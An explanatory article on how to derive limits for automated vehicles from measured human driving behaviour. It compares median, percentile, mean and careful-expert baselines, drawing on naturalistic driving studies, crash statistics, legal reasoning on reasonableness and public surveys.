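# Setting AI limits from measured human behaviour: median, tail or expert

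## What it means to set a machine's limits from human behaviour

A human-reference norm is a limit or pass mark for a machine, based on what people do or achieve. For example, a norm may allow an automated car to follow other cars as closely as human drivers do, or require it to crash no more often than they do. Another may require an AI system to solve as many test problems as a person would. The human figure, group or model that the machine is compared with is the human baseline. Choosing it is the main difficulty in setting a norm, because people differ. A norm based on the typical person may permit things that one based on a careful professional forbids. Road driving has the most detailed measurements of human behaviour and the longest disputes over which baseline to use. The same choice has since come up in AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) and in limits on how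 AI systems behave.

Take one concrete case. An automated car is on a motorway behind another car. How close may it get? Engineers usually express the gap as headway, the time in seconds a car needs to reach the present position of the car ahead. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) a headway of one second is 30 metres of road. A minimum headway is a behavioural limit, meaning a bound on what the machine may do. Suppose a regulator wants that minimum to come from people, and has measured the usual headway of twenty drivers on the same road. The figures here are invented, in seconds, from shortest to longest:

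0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 3.1, 4.4

A distribution is a set of values like this, together with how often each one occurs. The median is the value with half of the measured cases below it and half above. Here it lies between the tenth and eleventh drivers, at 1.4 seconds. The mean, the usual meaning of "average", is the total divided by the number of cases. Here that is 32 seconds over 20 drivers, or 1.6 seconds. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the cases fall. Two of the twenty drivers keep less than 0.7 seconds, so 0.7 is the 10th percentile; by the same method, 2.8 is the 90th. The tails are the rare cases at either end, such as the driver at 0.4 seconds, only 12 metres from the car in front, and the one at 4.4 seconds. Suppose also that the driver at 2.2 seconds is an advanced driving instructor.

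| Where the limit comes from | Minimum headway | Gap at 30 m/s | Drivers (of 20) who break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.7 s | 21 m | 2 |
| Median | 1.4 s | 42 m | 10 |
| Mean | 1.6 s | 48 m | 12 |
| The instructor | 2.2 s | 66 m | 16 |

All four limits come from the same people on the same road, and the longest is about three times the shortest. The measurements alone don't determine which limit to use.

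By definition, half the drivers break a limit set at the median, so using it as a minimum requires the machine to do something that half the population does not do. The mean is sensitive to the tails. If the most cautious driver dropped back from 4.4 seconds to 8.4, the mean would rise to 1.8 seconds and every automated car would have to leave another six metres, although no other driver had changed. The median would not move. A percentile is meaningless until one knows which tail is dangerous. Short headways are dangerous, so a limit at the 10th percentile of headway is permissive, whereas high speeds are dangerous, so a limit at the 10th percentile of speed is very strict.

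### Actions, outcomes and ability

A minimum headway restricts an action. It applies at every moment, and an observer with a radar could check it in seconds. A regulator might instead set a pass mark on outcomes, such as crashes per million miles, which takes a very large number of miles to check. Or the regulator might require a score for ability, based on how many set tasks the machine can do. People arguing about whether a machine is "as good as a human" often switch between these measures, which can give very different answers for the same machine.

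In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured all three on one system. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system (software and hardware that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions), in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. It was extremely cautious when following other cars. In 120 runs behind a leading vehicle, its headway while cruising never fell below 5.5 seconds, which satisfies every limit in the table above by a wide margin.

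Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of 3 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

Autoware passed 6 of 14 driving competencies, where a pass meant no collision in any test case. The testers graded the difficulty of most cases by human braking. In a typical high-risk case, avoiding the crash took harder braking than people showed in 99 per cent of comparable recorded events. The system coped with vehicles cutting in and with traffic lights. It hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of the runs in which someone stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, and it never steered aside in 153 runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues note that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The example is still a useful warning that a car can keep a longer gap than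 nearly any human driver and crash a thousand times as often.

Averages also behave differently for outcomes than for actions. At 3 crashes per million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about once in 28 years. Most drivers have no crash in any given year, so the median is zero, which is not a usable pass mark for a fleet that covers millions of miles. The alternative is the mean, but a few drivers with many crashes can raise it substantially.

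If seventeen of the twenty drivers in the earlier example have no crashes over ten years, two have one each, and the driver who keeps a 0.4-second headway has six, the mean is 0.4 crashes per driver. That one driver accounts for three quarters of the crashes. Without that driver, the mean falls to about 0.1, while the median headway rises only from 1.4 seconds to 1.5. Because the worst drivers strongly affect the average crash rate but barely affect the median headway, "as safe as the average driver" and "follows like the median driver" set very different standards, even when both come from the same group.

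### What people do and what they ought to do

All of these figures are descriptive norms, meaning they describe what people usually do. This can differ from what people ought to do, which is a prescriptive norm. If most drivers follow too closely, a machine that copies the median driver will too.

Courts faced this problem long before automated cars existed. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the American east coast. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale, and lost one barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds that evening, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and did not work. The owner's natural defence was that tugs on that coast did not generally carry receivers; only one line supplied them.

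The American judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. He accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but held that common practice is never the measure of prudence, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Legal scholars still cite the case for the principle that custom does not settle what is reasonable.

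In fact, there was no settled custom against radios. Some operators had them, and Hand reasoned that those who thought a receiver necessary were right and the others too slack. He also gave weight to four other tows that had put in at the breakwater that afternoon, though at least three of their masters had acted partly on a milder forecast. He treated their decision as the opinion of impartial experts, formed in the conditions at issue. So he consulted the behaviour of careful people in setting the standard. By the same reasoning, a survey showing that most drivers keep a gap of a second and a half would not refute a driving manual that recommends three seconds.

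### "Normal" and "reasonable"

Ordinary language makes the two kinds of norm harder to separate. In *Normality*, the psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked one group of people for the average amount of twenty things, a second group for the ideal amount and a third for the normal amount. People put average daily television viewing at 4 hours, the ideal at 2.3 and the normal amount at 3. For the share of students who cheat on an exam, the figures were 35 per cent, 3.5 per cent and 16 per cent. "Normal" fell between average and ideal for 70 per cent of the topics, where chance would give about a third. One exception was cheating on taxes, where participants put the normal amount slightly above the average. In a later experiment, Bear and Knobe separately varied the average length and the best length of an invented hunting tool, and both affected the length that participants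 called normal.

People also tend to place "reasonable", the word courts use, between the average and the ideal. In experiments reported in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia (2018), people put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the legally reasonable at 10. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of them, the "reasonable" figure was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85 per cent of the questions. In India this was true for only 30 per cent, though the Indian answers were strange in other ways (the ideal rate of school bullying came out higher than the average rate). Tobia (2026) reviews the research since then in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and still interprets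 "reasonable" as an intermediate standard.

Common practice seems to influence judgments of negligence strongly. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) gave people accounts of possible negligence and varied what they learned about how others behave. That information consistently changed their verdicts, while whether the precaution was worth its cost never did. Tobia and colleagues point out that the instructions, which resembled those given to real juries, used the phrase "ordinary care" and so may have steered participants towards custom. They also report a survey of more than 600 American law professors, of whom 84 per cent thought that what is customary should inform judgments of reasonableness and 70 per cent thought that what is good or fair should.

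None of this settles which standard is right. Tobia argues that the law should apply the blend itself, as well as expect jurors to use it. He quotes an opposing view from the legal theorist Peter Westen, who holds that reasonableness measures what it is right to do and that average people often fall short of it.

People who set limits for machines can easily mistake a blended "normal" for a measurement. Liu and colleagues sorted following gaps into five bands and called headways from 0.9 to 2.2 seconds "normal". That band contains the human motorway mean, which was 1.42 seconds in the recordings of Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, but its lower edge is the point below which German traffic law treats a gap as dangerous. A car counts as aggressive below 0.5 seconds, which is close to a low percentile of human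 headways, and as ultra-conservative above 3 seconds, which is the gap driving manuals advise. Mixing what drivers do with what others tell them to do is a defensible way to build a test, but someone who took "normal" to mean "usual" would misread it.

### Four positions

People hold roughly four positions on whose behaviour should set a machine's limits. Some would let the machine do what the median or mean human does. Others would set the limit at a chosen percentile of human behaviour, or require the machine to do better than a stated share of people. A third group would use the standard of a careful expert, real or imagined, such as the "careful and competent" driver of British law, even if few people drive that way. A fourth would use no human baseline and derive the limit from physics, a tolerable level of risk or a fixed rule.

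## How naturalistic studies measure ordinary driving

Setting a limit at the median or another percentile of human driving requires a record of how people ordinarily drive. Such records come from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive their own cars as usual while instruments in the car record them. The largest was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which recorded about 3,400 drivers at six sites in the United States between 2010 and 2013.

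*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo each supplied more than a fifth of the study's data, and the rest came from Durham in North Carolina, State College in Pennsylvania and Bloomington in Indiana. Four cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands, and the road in front and behind. A forward radar measured the distance to other vehicles, accelerometers registered braking and swerving, and the recorder read the speed and pedal positions from the car's electronics. Recording usually began about half a minute after the driver switched on the ignition and ended when the driver switched it off.

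Only people who had signed a consent form could take part, but people lend their cars, so staff checked almost 6.5 million trip files by hand to see who was driving. They kept about 5.5 million, or 85 per cent.

### From tenths of a second to a distribution

In *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, Beale and Ali (2025) turned these recordings into distributions of speed, speeding, lane position, following distance and headway. They cut each trip into steps of a tenth of a second. For each step, they took the car's speed, the speed limit from a digital map and the distance to the car ahead, and calculated the headway from the speed and distance. They then assigned the headway to a bin, a narrow range of values that the analysis treats as one, and added the distance the car travelled during the step to the bin's total. Headway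 bins are a quarter of a second wide, and speed bins are 2.5 mph wide.

For example, a car doing 65 mph, 40 metres behind another, has a headway of 1.38 seconds. In a tenth of a second it covers 2.9 metres, which are added to the bin for headways of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. After all the trips are added, each bin holds the total distance the volunteers drove at headways in that range. Dividing each bin's distance by the total for all the bins gives the share of driving done in each range.

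Beale and Ali count 34.4 million miles in total, which agrees with the roughly 35 million given in the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* Some publications still cite an older total of about 50 million, from the Transportation Research Board's *Naturalistic Driving Study* (2015).

Adding up the miles driven at each headway loses the order of events. A mile at 0.6 seconds may come from one long spell of tailgating, or from hundreds of moments when another car had just cut in and the driver was already dropping back. So a regulator who treats the shortest tenth of headways as gaps that drivers choose includes some that other people imposed on them. Counting in miles also gives fast driving more weight, since a minute at 60 mph adds ten times as much to a bin as a minute at 6 mph.

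### Pooling miles or pooling drivers

Beale and Ali plot each distribution in two ways. The first plot pools the miles of all drivers. For the second, they calculate the percentage of each driver's miles that falls in each bin and show how that percentage varies across drivers.

The pooled share of miles driven close behind another car can be very different from the median driver's share. Suppose one driver covers 20,000 miles behind other cars, 40 per cent of them with a gap of less than one second, while two others cover 5,000 miles each, 10 per cent of them that close. Of the 30,000 pooled miles, 9,000, or 30 per cent, are at less than a second, but the median driver's share is only 10 per cent. The amounts of driving were about as uneven in SHRP 2, where Hankey and colleagues found that about a third of the vehicles produced 1,000 trip files or fewer and about one in nine produced more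 than 3,000.

Pooled miles show what a car in traffic is likely to have behind it, while percentages for each driver describe people. Headline figures from driving studies are often based on miles, whereas "as close as the median driver follows" sounds like a statement about people, and the invented example in the previous section counted each of its twenty drivers equally. The tables behind the plots include an anonymous number for each driver, so a regulator can calculate either kind of figure.

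### The headways of younger and older drivers

The clearest published example from the pooled data compares drivers aged 16 to 19 with drivers aged 65 to 69 on roads with a 65-mph limit. The younger drivers drove 78,000 miles with a detected vehicle ahead, and the older drivers drove 44,000. The running totals in the table are sums of Beale and Ali's percentages.

| Headway (seconds) | Aged 16–19, % of miles | Running total | Aged 65–69, % of miles | Running total |
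|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3.23 | 3.46 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 9.46 | 12.92 | 3.62 | 4.50 |
| 0.75 to 1.0 | 12.45 | 25.37 | 6.94 | 11.44 |
| 1.0 to 1.25 | 12.13 | 37.50 | 8.91 | 20.35 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 10.16 | 47.66 | 9.24 | 29.59 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 8.32 | 55.98 | 8.67 | 38.26 |
| 1.75 to 2.0 | 6.92 | 62.90 | 8.07 | 46.33 |

The teenagers spent 63 per cent of these miles at less than two seconds, and the older drivers 46 per cent. Interpolating within the bins gives a median of about 1.6 seconds for the teenagers and just over 2 seconds for the older drivers, with 10th percentiles of about 0.7 and 0.95 seconds.

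A minimum headway set at the median would be about half a second longer, or about 15 metres at 65 mph, if the regulator based it on drivers in their late sixties.

Both groups often followed more closely than the three seconds advised in driving manuals. The gap was under two seconds for most of the teenagers' miles and nearly half of the older drivers' miles. It was under 0.9 seconds, the German legal threshold, for about a fifth of the teenagers' miles and about 9 per cent of the older drivers' miles.

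These medians also depend on what counts as following. Ivanco, in *Analysis of the Headway Distance from a Subset of SHRP2*, gives the radar's range as 200 metres, which is nearly seven seconds at 65 mph. A driver that far behind another car is hardly following it. If an analyst dropped the longest tenth of the teenagers' headways for this reason, their median would fall from about 1.6 seconds to 1.4 without any change in how they drove. Differences in this definition may help explain the shorter motorway mean that Huang and colleagues found.

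Headway also varies with speed. Ivanco analysed only steady following and found that above 80 km/h the average gap levelled off at about 40 metres. That gap is a headway of 1.8 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 110 km/h, so a single human headway for all speeds would misdescribe these drivers.

Short gaps are common, and drivers who keep them don't watch the road closely enough to offset the added crash risk. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) combined simulated rear-end crashes with recordings from about 50 drivers whom Volvo employed to collect data, in cars that tracked where they looked. Drivers looked away a little less at a gap of 0.7 seconds than at 3.1 seconds. This difference in glances cut the estimated crash risk at the short gap by about a quarter, but the risk was still substantially higher than at the long gap. Olleja concludes that observed behaviour alone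 is a problematic basis for the safety targets of driver assistance systems, and the evidence on headway supports this.

Speeds on the same roads raise a similar problem. The teenagers in Beale and Ali's study drove 315,000 miles there, about 77 per cent of them at speeds between the limit and 15 mph above it. Wherever the remaining miles fall, their median speed was roughly 5 to 8 mph over the limit. An automated car that copied that median would break the law most of the time, except where road authorities set the limit from observed speeds. Whether the young women or the young men sped more depends on the range chosen. The women drove 32 per cent of their miles at 7.5 to 15 mph over the limit, compared with 28 per cent for the men, but across the whole range from 0 to 15 mph over, the men were one percentage point ahead.

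### Volunteers, cameras and radar

The drivers in SHRP 2 were not a random sample of Americans. According to *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, which uses the same data, the researchers used random telephone dialling and public advertising to recruit more than 18,000 people for screening. To qualify, people had to hold a licence, drive at least three days a week, and own a suitable car in good mechanical order that they planned to keep. The sample therefore leaves out occasional drivers, people with cars in poor mechanical order, and people unwilling to be filmed.

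The researchers also deliberately recruited extra younger and older drivers, to have enough people of every age to study crash risk, and favoured newer cars, whose electronics gave better data. Antin, Stulce and colleagues (2015) warn in *Naturalistic Driving Study* that many raw figures will not represent the country unless analysts adjust for these choices.

The headway table gives an idea of how much such adjustments can matter. Weighting the two age groups by miles driven gives a median of about 1.76 seconds, and weighting them equally gives about 1.85. At 65 mph the difference is under three metres, which is small compared with the gap between the groups. Adjustment can also only correct for what the researchers measured, such as age, and not for whatever makes a person willing to volunteer.

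The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which coordinated the study, told the volunteers in advance about the cameras it would install. People who run such studies say that drivers soon forget the equipment. *Naturalistic Driving Study in Brazil* provides some support for this, reporting that drivers who knew researchers were observing them still scratched themselves and put on make-up in front of the camera. This shows that they were relaxed, but they may still have driven differently than they would have unobserved. If the cameras did make people more careful, they normally leave shorter gaps and drive faster than the recordings show. The teenagers' speeds suggest that the cameras didn't affect them very strongly.

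Radar can also miss vehicles or report ones that are not there. Headway can be measured only when the system detects a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the teenagers' 78,000 miles of headway data cover only a quarter of the miles they drove on 65-mph roads. For much of the rest, there must have been no vehicle close ahead, but the radar may have missed some. To remove false detections, called "ghost" targets, Ivanco kept only objects that stayed in view for at least ten seconds and within 2.25 metres either side of the car's path. A filter like this also removes brief real encounters, including many cars that cut in, which often leave the shortest gaps.

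The recordings are also at least thirteen years old. Few cars at the time could keep their distance from the car ahead automatically, and many now can. A new study would give a more current median, but it would partly measure the settings manufacturers chose for their cruise control. All six sites are in one country, so the figures are weak evidence about how people drive in India or Italy, for example.

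### How researchers find crashes and near-crashes

The SHRP 2 team had too much video to watch, more than a million hours, so it used software to find possibly dangerous moments. Hankey and colleagues describe a dozen triggers, each of which searched the recordings for a pattern of motion that often accompanies a crash or near-crash. The most productive trigger detected braking of at least 0.65 g, which slows a car by about 14 mph every second. Others detected swerves, sideways acceleration or the activation of anti-lock brakes. Drivers could also press a button to mark an incident, and some reported crashes afterwards.

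Trained reviewers then watched the video of each candidate. They counted any measurable contact with an object, or any unplanned departure from the road, as a crash. They counted an event as a near-crash if there was no contact but someone made, or needed to make, a rapid, unpremeditated evasive manoeuvre. Most candidates were false alarms. Even for the hard-braking trigger, only 22 per cent of candidates were crashes, near-crashes or milder conflicts, and for the button the figure was 15 per cent.

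The search produced 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. For comparison, the team drew a balanced sample of 20,000 short stretches of ordinary driving, with at least one from every driver. Without this sample, researchers could easily blame crashes on behaviour that is also common in ordinary driving, such as checking mirrors.

The study defines "crash" broadly. Of the 1,541 crashes on its public website, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn. 271 were serious enough that someone would probably have had to report them to the police, and 112 were in the most severe class, which includes injuries, rollovers and airbag deployments. Over 34.4 million miles, that is about 45 crashes per million miles by the widest definition, 8 by the middle one and 3 by the narrowest.

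Near-crashes are harder to count, and Hankey and colleagues expect that many more remain undetected. In their example, a car almost hits the volunteer's car from the side. If the volunteer doesn't brake or swerve, no trigger fires, and the event is found only if the volunteer presses the button. The triggers are therefore much better at finding near-crashes in which the driver reacted hard and in time than those in which the driver noticed nothing and was lucky. A human baseline built from these events would miss some of the worst human performance.

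The reviewers' judgement also adds some noise. When they coded crashes and near-crashes, they matched an expert's answers 88 per cent of the time on average, but only 70 to 80 per cent of the time when identifying the driver's evasive manoeuvre. They also saw each event from only one car and usually knew very little about what the other driver was doing. Researchers still use these near-crashes widely, including to test the reference driver models in UN vehicle rules.

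### Watching from above

A camera above the road avoids some of these difficulties. For the highD dataset, researchers flew drones over six stretches of German motorway in 2017 and 2018 and extracted every vehicle's path from the video. The dataset contains 60 recordings of about 17 minutes each, covering some 110,000 vehicles (Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe, 2022, *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*).

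The highD drone filmed everyone who passed, not just volunteers, and measured each gap from above without relying on a radar in the following car. But each stretch of road was only about 420 metres long, which a car at 30 metres per second crosses in 14 seconds. The dataset is therefore good evidence of the gaps in traffic at those six places but contains almost no information about any one driver's habits. A driver who has just pulled in behind a lorry looks the same as one who always follows that closely. The recordings total about 17 hours, all on straight motorway, and include no crashes.

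### Whether ordinary driving can stand in for crashes

Detailed crash data are scarce, and many countries have none, so Olleja and colleagues tested whether engineers could build realistic crashes from ordinary driving data instead. They took 378 moments from highD in which the car ahead braked, and 131 rear-end near-crashes from SHRP 2. In a simulation, they replaced the following driver with one who never reacted, as if asleep, so that the car continued at a constant speed until it hit the one in front. They compared the simulated crashes with 134 real rear-end crashes on German motorways, which investigators had reconstructed for GIDAS, a database of crashes in and around Hannover and Dresden.

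The crashes generated from near-crashes developed about as quickly as real crashes in which the car ahead had braked. Those generated from everyday driving took much longer to develop because the cars ahead had braked more gently. Impact speeds in both sets were far too low, even though both assumed a driver who never reacts, which is close to the worst case.

These errors carry over into estimates of how well a safety system works. Olleja and colleagues applied a simple automatic emergency braking system to all three sets. It prevented 84 per cent of the real crashes, 91 per cent of those made from near-crashes and 97 per cent of those made from everyday driving. An engineer with only the drone data would expect 3 per cent of crashes to remain, but 16 per cent of the real ones did.

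Some of the mismatch comes from the comparison. GIDAS includes a crash only if investigators suspect that someone was hurt, which skews the sample towards high speeds, while the SHRP 2 events came from American roads of all kinds, many of them slow. Olleja and colleagues still consider near-crashes a useful supplement when engineers compare braking systems, but they prefer real crash data where it exists. They found small samples of everyday driving of little use for such comparisons.

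The main reason is that most of the real crashes were of a different kind. In ordinary traffic, cars follow one another at similar speeds. When the danger began, the two cars' speeds differed by at most 10 km/h in 89 per cent of the highD cases and 75 per cent of the SHRP 2 cases, but in only 13 per cent of the real crashes. In more than half of the German crashes, according to Olleja's later thesis, the car ahead had not braked. It was moving slowly or standing still, and the driver behind approached fast and reacted too late. A drone would record the start of such a crash only if it were hovering over the end of a traffic jam at the right moment.

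## The case for the typical driver

The main argument for basing a behavioural limit on the median or mean driver is that people on the road can more easily predict a car that drives like most others. Supporters add that researchers can measure typical driving, that almost anyone understands "as safe as the average driver", and that a machine which crashes less than people do prevents injuries from the day it replaces them. Predictability is a reason to copy the median driver's actions, such as headway and speed, while the argument about injuries concerns the average crash rate. Headway is a poor guide to crash rate, since Autoware kept long gaps and still crashed often.

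### Fitting in with traffic

In their 2018 study of "robot driver etiquette", Huang and colleagues argued that automated cars should drive predictably and "merge into the local driving culture". Human drivers caused most of the crashes involving automated test cars in California, but the researchers suspected that the test cars contributed by driving strangely. To measure the driving culture around Ann Arbor, Michigan, they used recordings from a project that had equipped about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses with radios broadcasting their position and speed. Ninety-eight of the cars also had a camera that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead.

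Huang and colleagues extracted about 161,000 episodes of following, each longer than 50 seconds, and 422,000 cut-ins by other vehicles from the camera data. They compared drivers by their mean headways, so everyone counted equally however far they drove. The median driver kept 1.39 seconds on highways and 2.03 seconds on local roads. The middle half of drivers kept between 1.21 and 1.60 seconds on highways, so a car that kept 1.4 seconds would look ordinary to everyone near it. This range is narrow partly because the study dropped gaps of more than 90 metres, which is a headway of three seconds at 30 metres per second, so people who follow the driving manual hardly appear.

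For lane changes, they used the tail instead of the median. They calculated that a robot whose lane changes were no more aggressive than 90 per cent of human ones could start to pull in 17 metres ahead of another car on a highway. At 30 metres per second, that gives the following driver less than 0.6 seconds, a gap within the range of human driving but not very considerate.

Speed was harder for Huang and colleagues to settle. Highway drivers with a clear road went well above the limit, especially where it was low, so a self-driving car that obeyed the limit would be much slower than the cars around it. The researchers call this a dilemma and do not resolve it. People who prefer fixed rules can take this as a reason not to copy human driving at all.

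Some evidence suggests that unusual driving makes a car more likely to be hit. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) analysed reports filed between 2014 and 2020 by companies testing automated cars in California. Other drivers ran into the back of the test cars 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for the human drivers in SHRP 2. Location explains part of the gap, since the companies tested mostly in towns and the SHRP 2 rate was 7.6 in business and industrial districts. The test cars were more often stationary than moving when hit, so Goodall suspected that the cause was where and when they stopped at junctions, rather than sudden braking.

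However, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's more recent *Rise of the machines* (2026) found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human drivers in the same areas and years. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, whereas Goodall counted every bump, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, it is now hard to argue that automated cars in general are rear-ended more often than human drivers. Waymo's cars may now drive more like humans, or they may avoid being hit in some other way, and crash rates alone can't show which.

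### From recordings to targets

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose core members in 2023 included Waymo, Cruise, General Motors and Volkswagen, has published a procedure for quantifying human driving. Its *Best Practice for Developing ADS Safety Performance Thresholds Based on Human Driving Behavior* (AVSC, 2023) proposes comparing automated cars with human drivers because people already judge driving that way.

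Matthew Chee, the consortium's principal engineer, explained the four steps to AutoVision News using the example of a car passing a cyclist.

1. The developer chooses a scenario and a behaviour, here how a vehicle passes a cyclist at the side of the road, and collects or buys recordings of people doing it.
2. The developer filters the recordings, for instance to keep only city streets.
3. The developer analyses what is left, including tests of statistical significance.
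4. The developer takes reference values from the analysis and uses them to set targets.

In Chee's example, the reference values might be that in over 50 per cent of cases of good driving, people slow to below a certain speed when they pass, and that in over 60 per cent they leave a certain gap. The developer then decides whether to match the human figure or be more cautious. The speed is close to a median, but the gap may be smaller than the median. If more than 60 per cent of good drivers leave at least that much room, a machine that leaves exactly that much passes closer than most of them do.

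Chee's wording also includes the condition "good". Naturalistic recordings contain plenty of bad driving, and AVSC tells developers to use only the good driving. Before anyone calculates a median, someone must therefore decide which drivers passed the cyclist well.

Deciding which driving to exclude as bad can matter more than choosing the statistic. Suppose eleven drivers pass a cyclist with gaps of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 5 and 6 feet. The median is 3.5 feet. It rises to 4.25 feet if the developer excludes gaps under 3 feet, and to 5 feet if the developer excludes gaps under 4 feet. The developer can't determine the right cut-off from the recordings. Using the gap to select the drivers whose gaps will be measured is also circular. A developer could avoid some of that circularity by filtering on something else, such as whether the driver was looking at the road, but that still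 requires a judgement about what good driving is. The AVSC procedure therefore gives the behaviour of the typical good driver, who is somewhere between the typical driver and the careful expert.

Its advantage is that a developer who follows it can tell a regulator where a target came from, and the regulator can object to the filter. But it covers only normal driving, so it gives no targets for how a car should respond when its equipment fails.

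### What the average crash rate includes

The average crash rate includes the crashes of drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, argues that a machine that only matches this rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Governments could require speed governors and alcohol locks in every new car but do not, so one could argue that society has accepted these risks. Goodall answers that the police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving, and that it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine as dangerous as a person who sometimes breaks them.

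Goodall then estimated how much safer a "model" driver is, meaning one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Earlier researchers had coded 905 SHRP 2 crashes and the study's sample of ordinary driving for signs of impairment, distraction and error. Only 12.3 per cent of the crashes happened during model driving. To turn that into a risk, Goodall also needed model driving's share of ordinary driving, and worked it out from the figures for distraction:

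- Distraction was present in 68.3 per cent of crashes and 51.9 per cent of ordinary driving, a ratio of about 1.32.
- Distracted driving was twice as risky as model driving, so the same ratio for model driving must be half of that, about 0.66.
- Dividing 12.3 per cent by 0.66 gives 18.7 per cent, the share of ordinary driving that was model driving.

Model driving thus made up 18.7 per cent of the driving but only 12.3 per cent of the crashes, so driving in general was about 1.5 times as risky. The crash rate for all SHRP 2 drivers, adjusted to the ages of American drivers, was 20.2 per million miles. (The figure of 45 in the previous section included tyre strikes and had no age adjustment.) Dividing by 1.5 gives about 13.5 for the model driver, a third less. Goodall made similar estimates for drivers with only some of these qualities:

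| Kind of driving | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Rested | 20.1 |
| Not impaired in any way | 19.5 |
| Cautious | 14.8 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Model (all of these) | 13.5 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the difference in the rate comes from excluding distracted driving, and very little from excluding drunk driving. On this evidence, the average driver is somewhere between distracted and attentive. The data probably understate alcohol's role, because people who let researchers film them are unlikely to drive drunk often, and because most of these crashes were minor, while alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal ones.

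Using the median instead of the mean does not solve the problem, because typical driving is also slightly distracted. Just over half of ordinary driving involved distraction, and less than a fifth met Goodall's standard.

In the last row of the table, drivers with a child in the back crashed half as often as the model driver. They may drive more gently, or at easier times and on easier roads. Goodall's model driver is law-abiding but not especially skilled, and some ordinary drivers seem to do better.

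The average can still serve as a minimum, and engineers often use it that way. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) puts the average German driver at one accident per 100,000 hours, but adds that the realistic target is to outperform good drivers.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

"Safer than the average driver" is easy to understand, but it may not reassure people who think they are much better than average. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed 504 American drivers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The drivers rated their own safety as a percentile of all drivers, then said how high a self-driving car would have to rank before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy it if it cost the same, or allow it on public roads.

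Eighty-one per cent of participants rated themselves safer than the median driver, and the median self-rating was the 74th percentile. The median participant wanted a self-driving car to rank 8.7 percentile points above themselves in safety before allowing it on public roads, and 66 per cent wanted it to be safer than they were.

Most drivers can be safer than the mean, as in the invented crash figures in the first section, but only half can be safer than the median. So if Nees's sample was typical, about three in ten participants were wrong about how safe they were.

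*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found much the same in larger samples. Among 896 Americans, the median self-rating was the 76th percentile. In a separate survey of 1,745, only 11 per cent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

Shariff and colleagues told half of their 1,925 participants about this bias, and the average self-rating fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. Those participants also became less demanding about human drivers, but what they required of a self-driving car did not change significantly. Across the whole experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be at the 79th percentile and a human driver at the 68th. So inflated self-ratings are only part of the explanation, and people also seem to hold machines to a higher standard.

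Such answers are hard to turn into a limit. Goodall imagines drivers at the 40th percentile who believe they are at the 70th and want a car at the 90th. They might want a car actually at the 90th percentile, or one 20 points better than themselves, which would be at the 60th. The questions were also hypothetical, and Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting into a self-driving car.

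A low opinion of other drivers doesn't seem to make people much more favourable to AI drivers either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a 2024 survey in which 49 per cent of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years before. Those more worried about local driving were slightly more favourable to AI drivers, other things being equal, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

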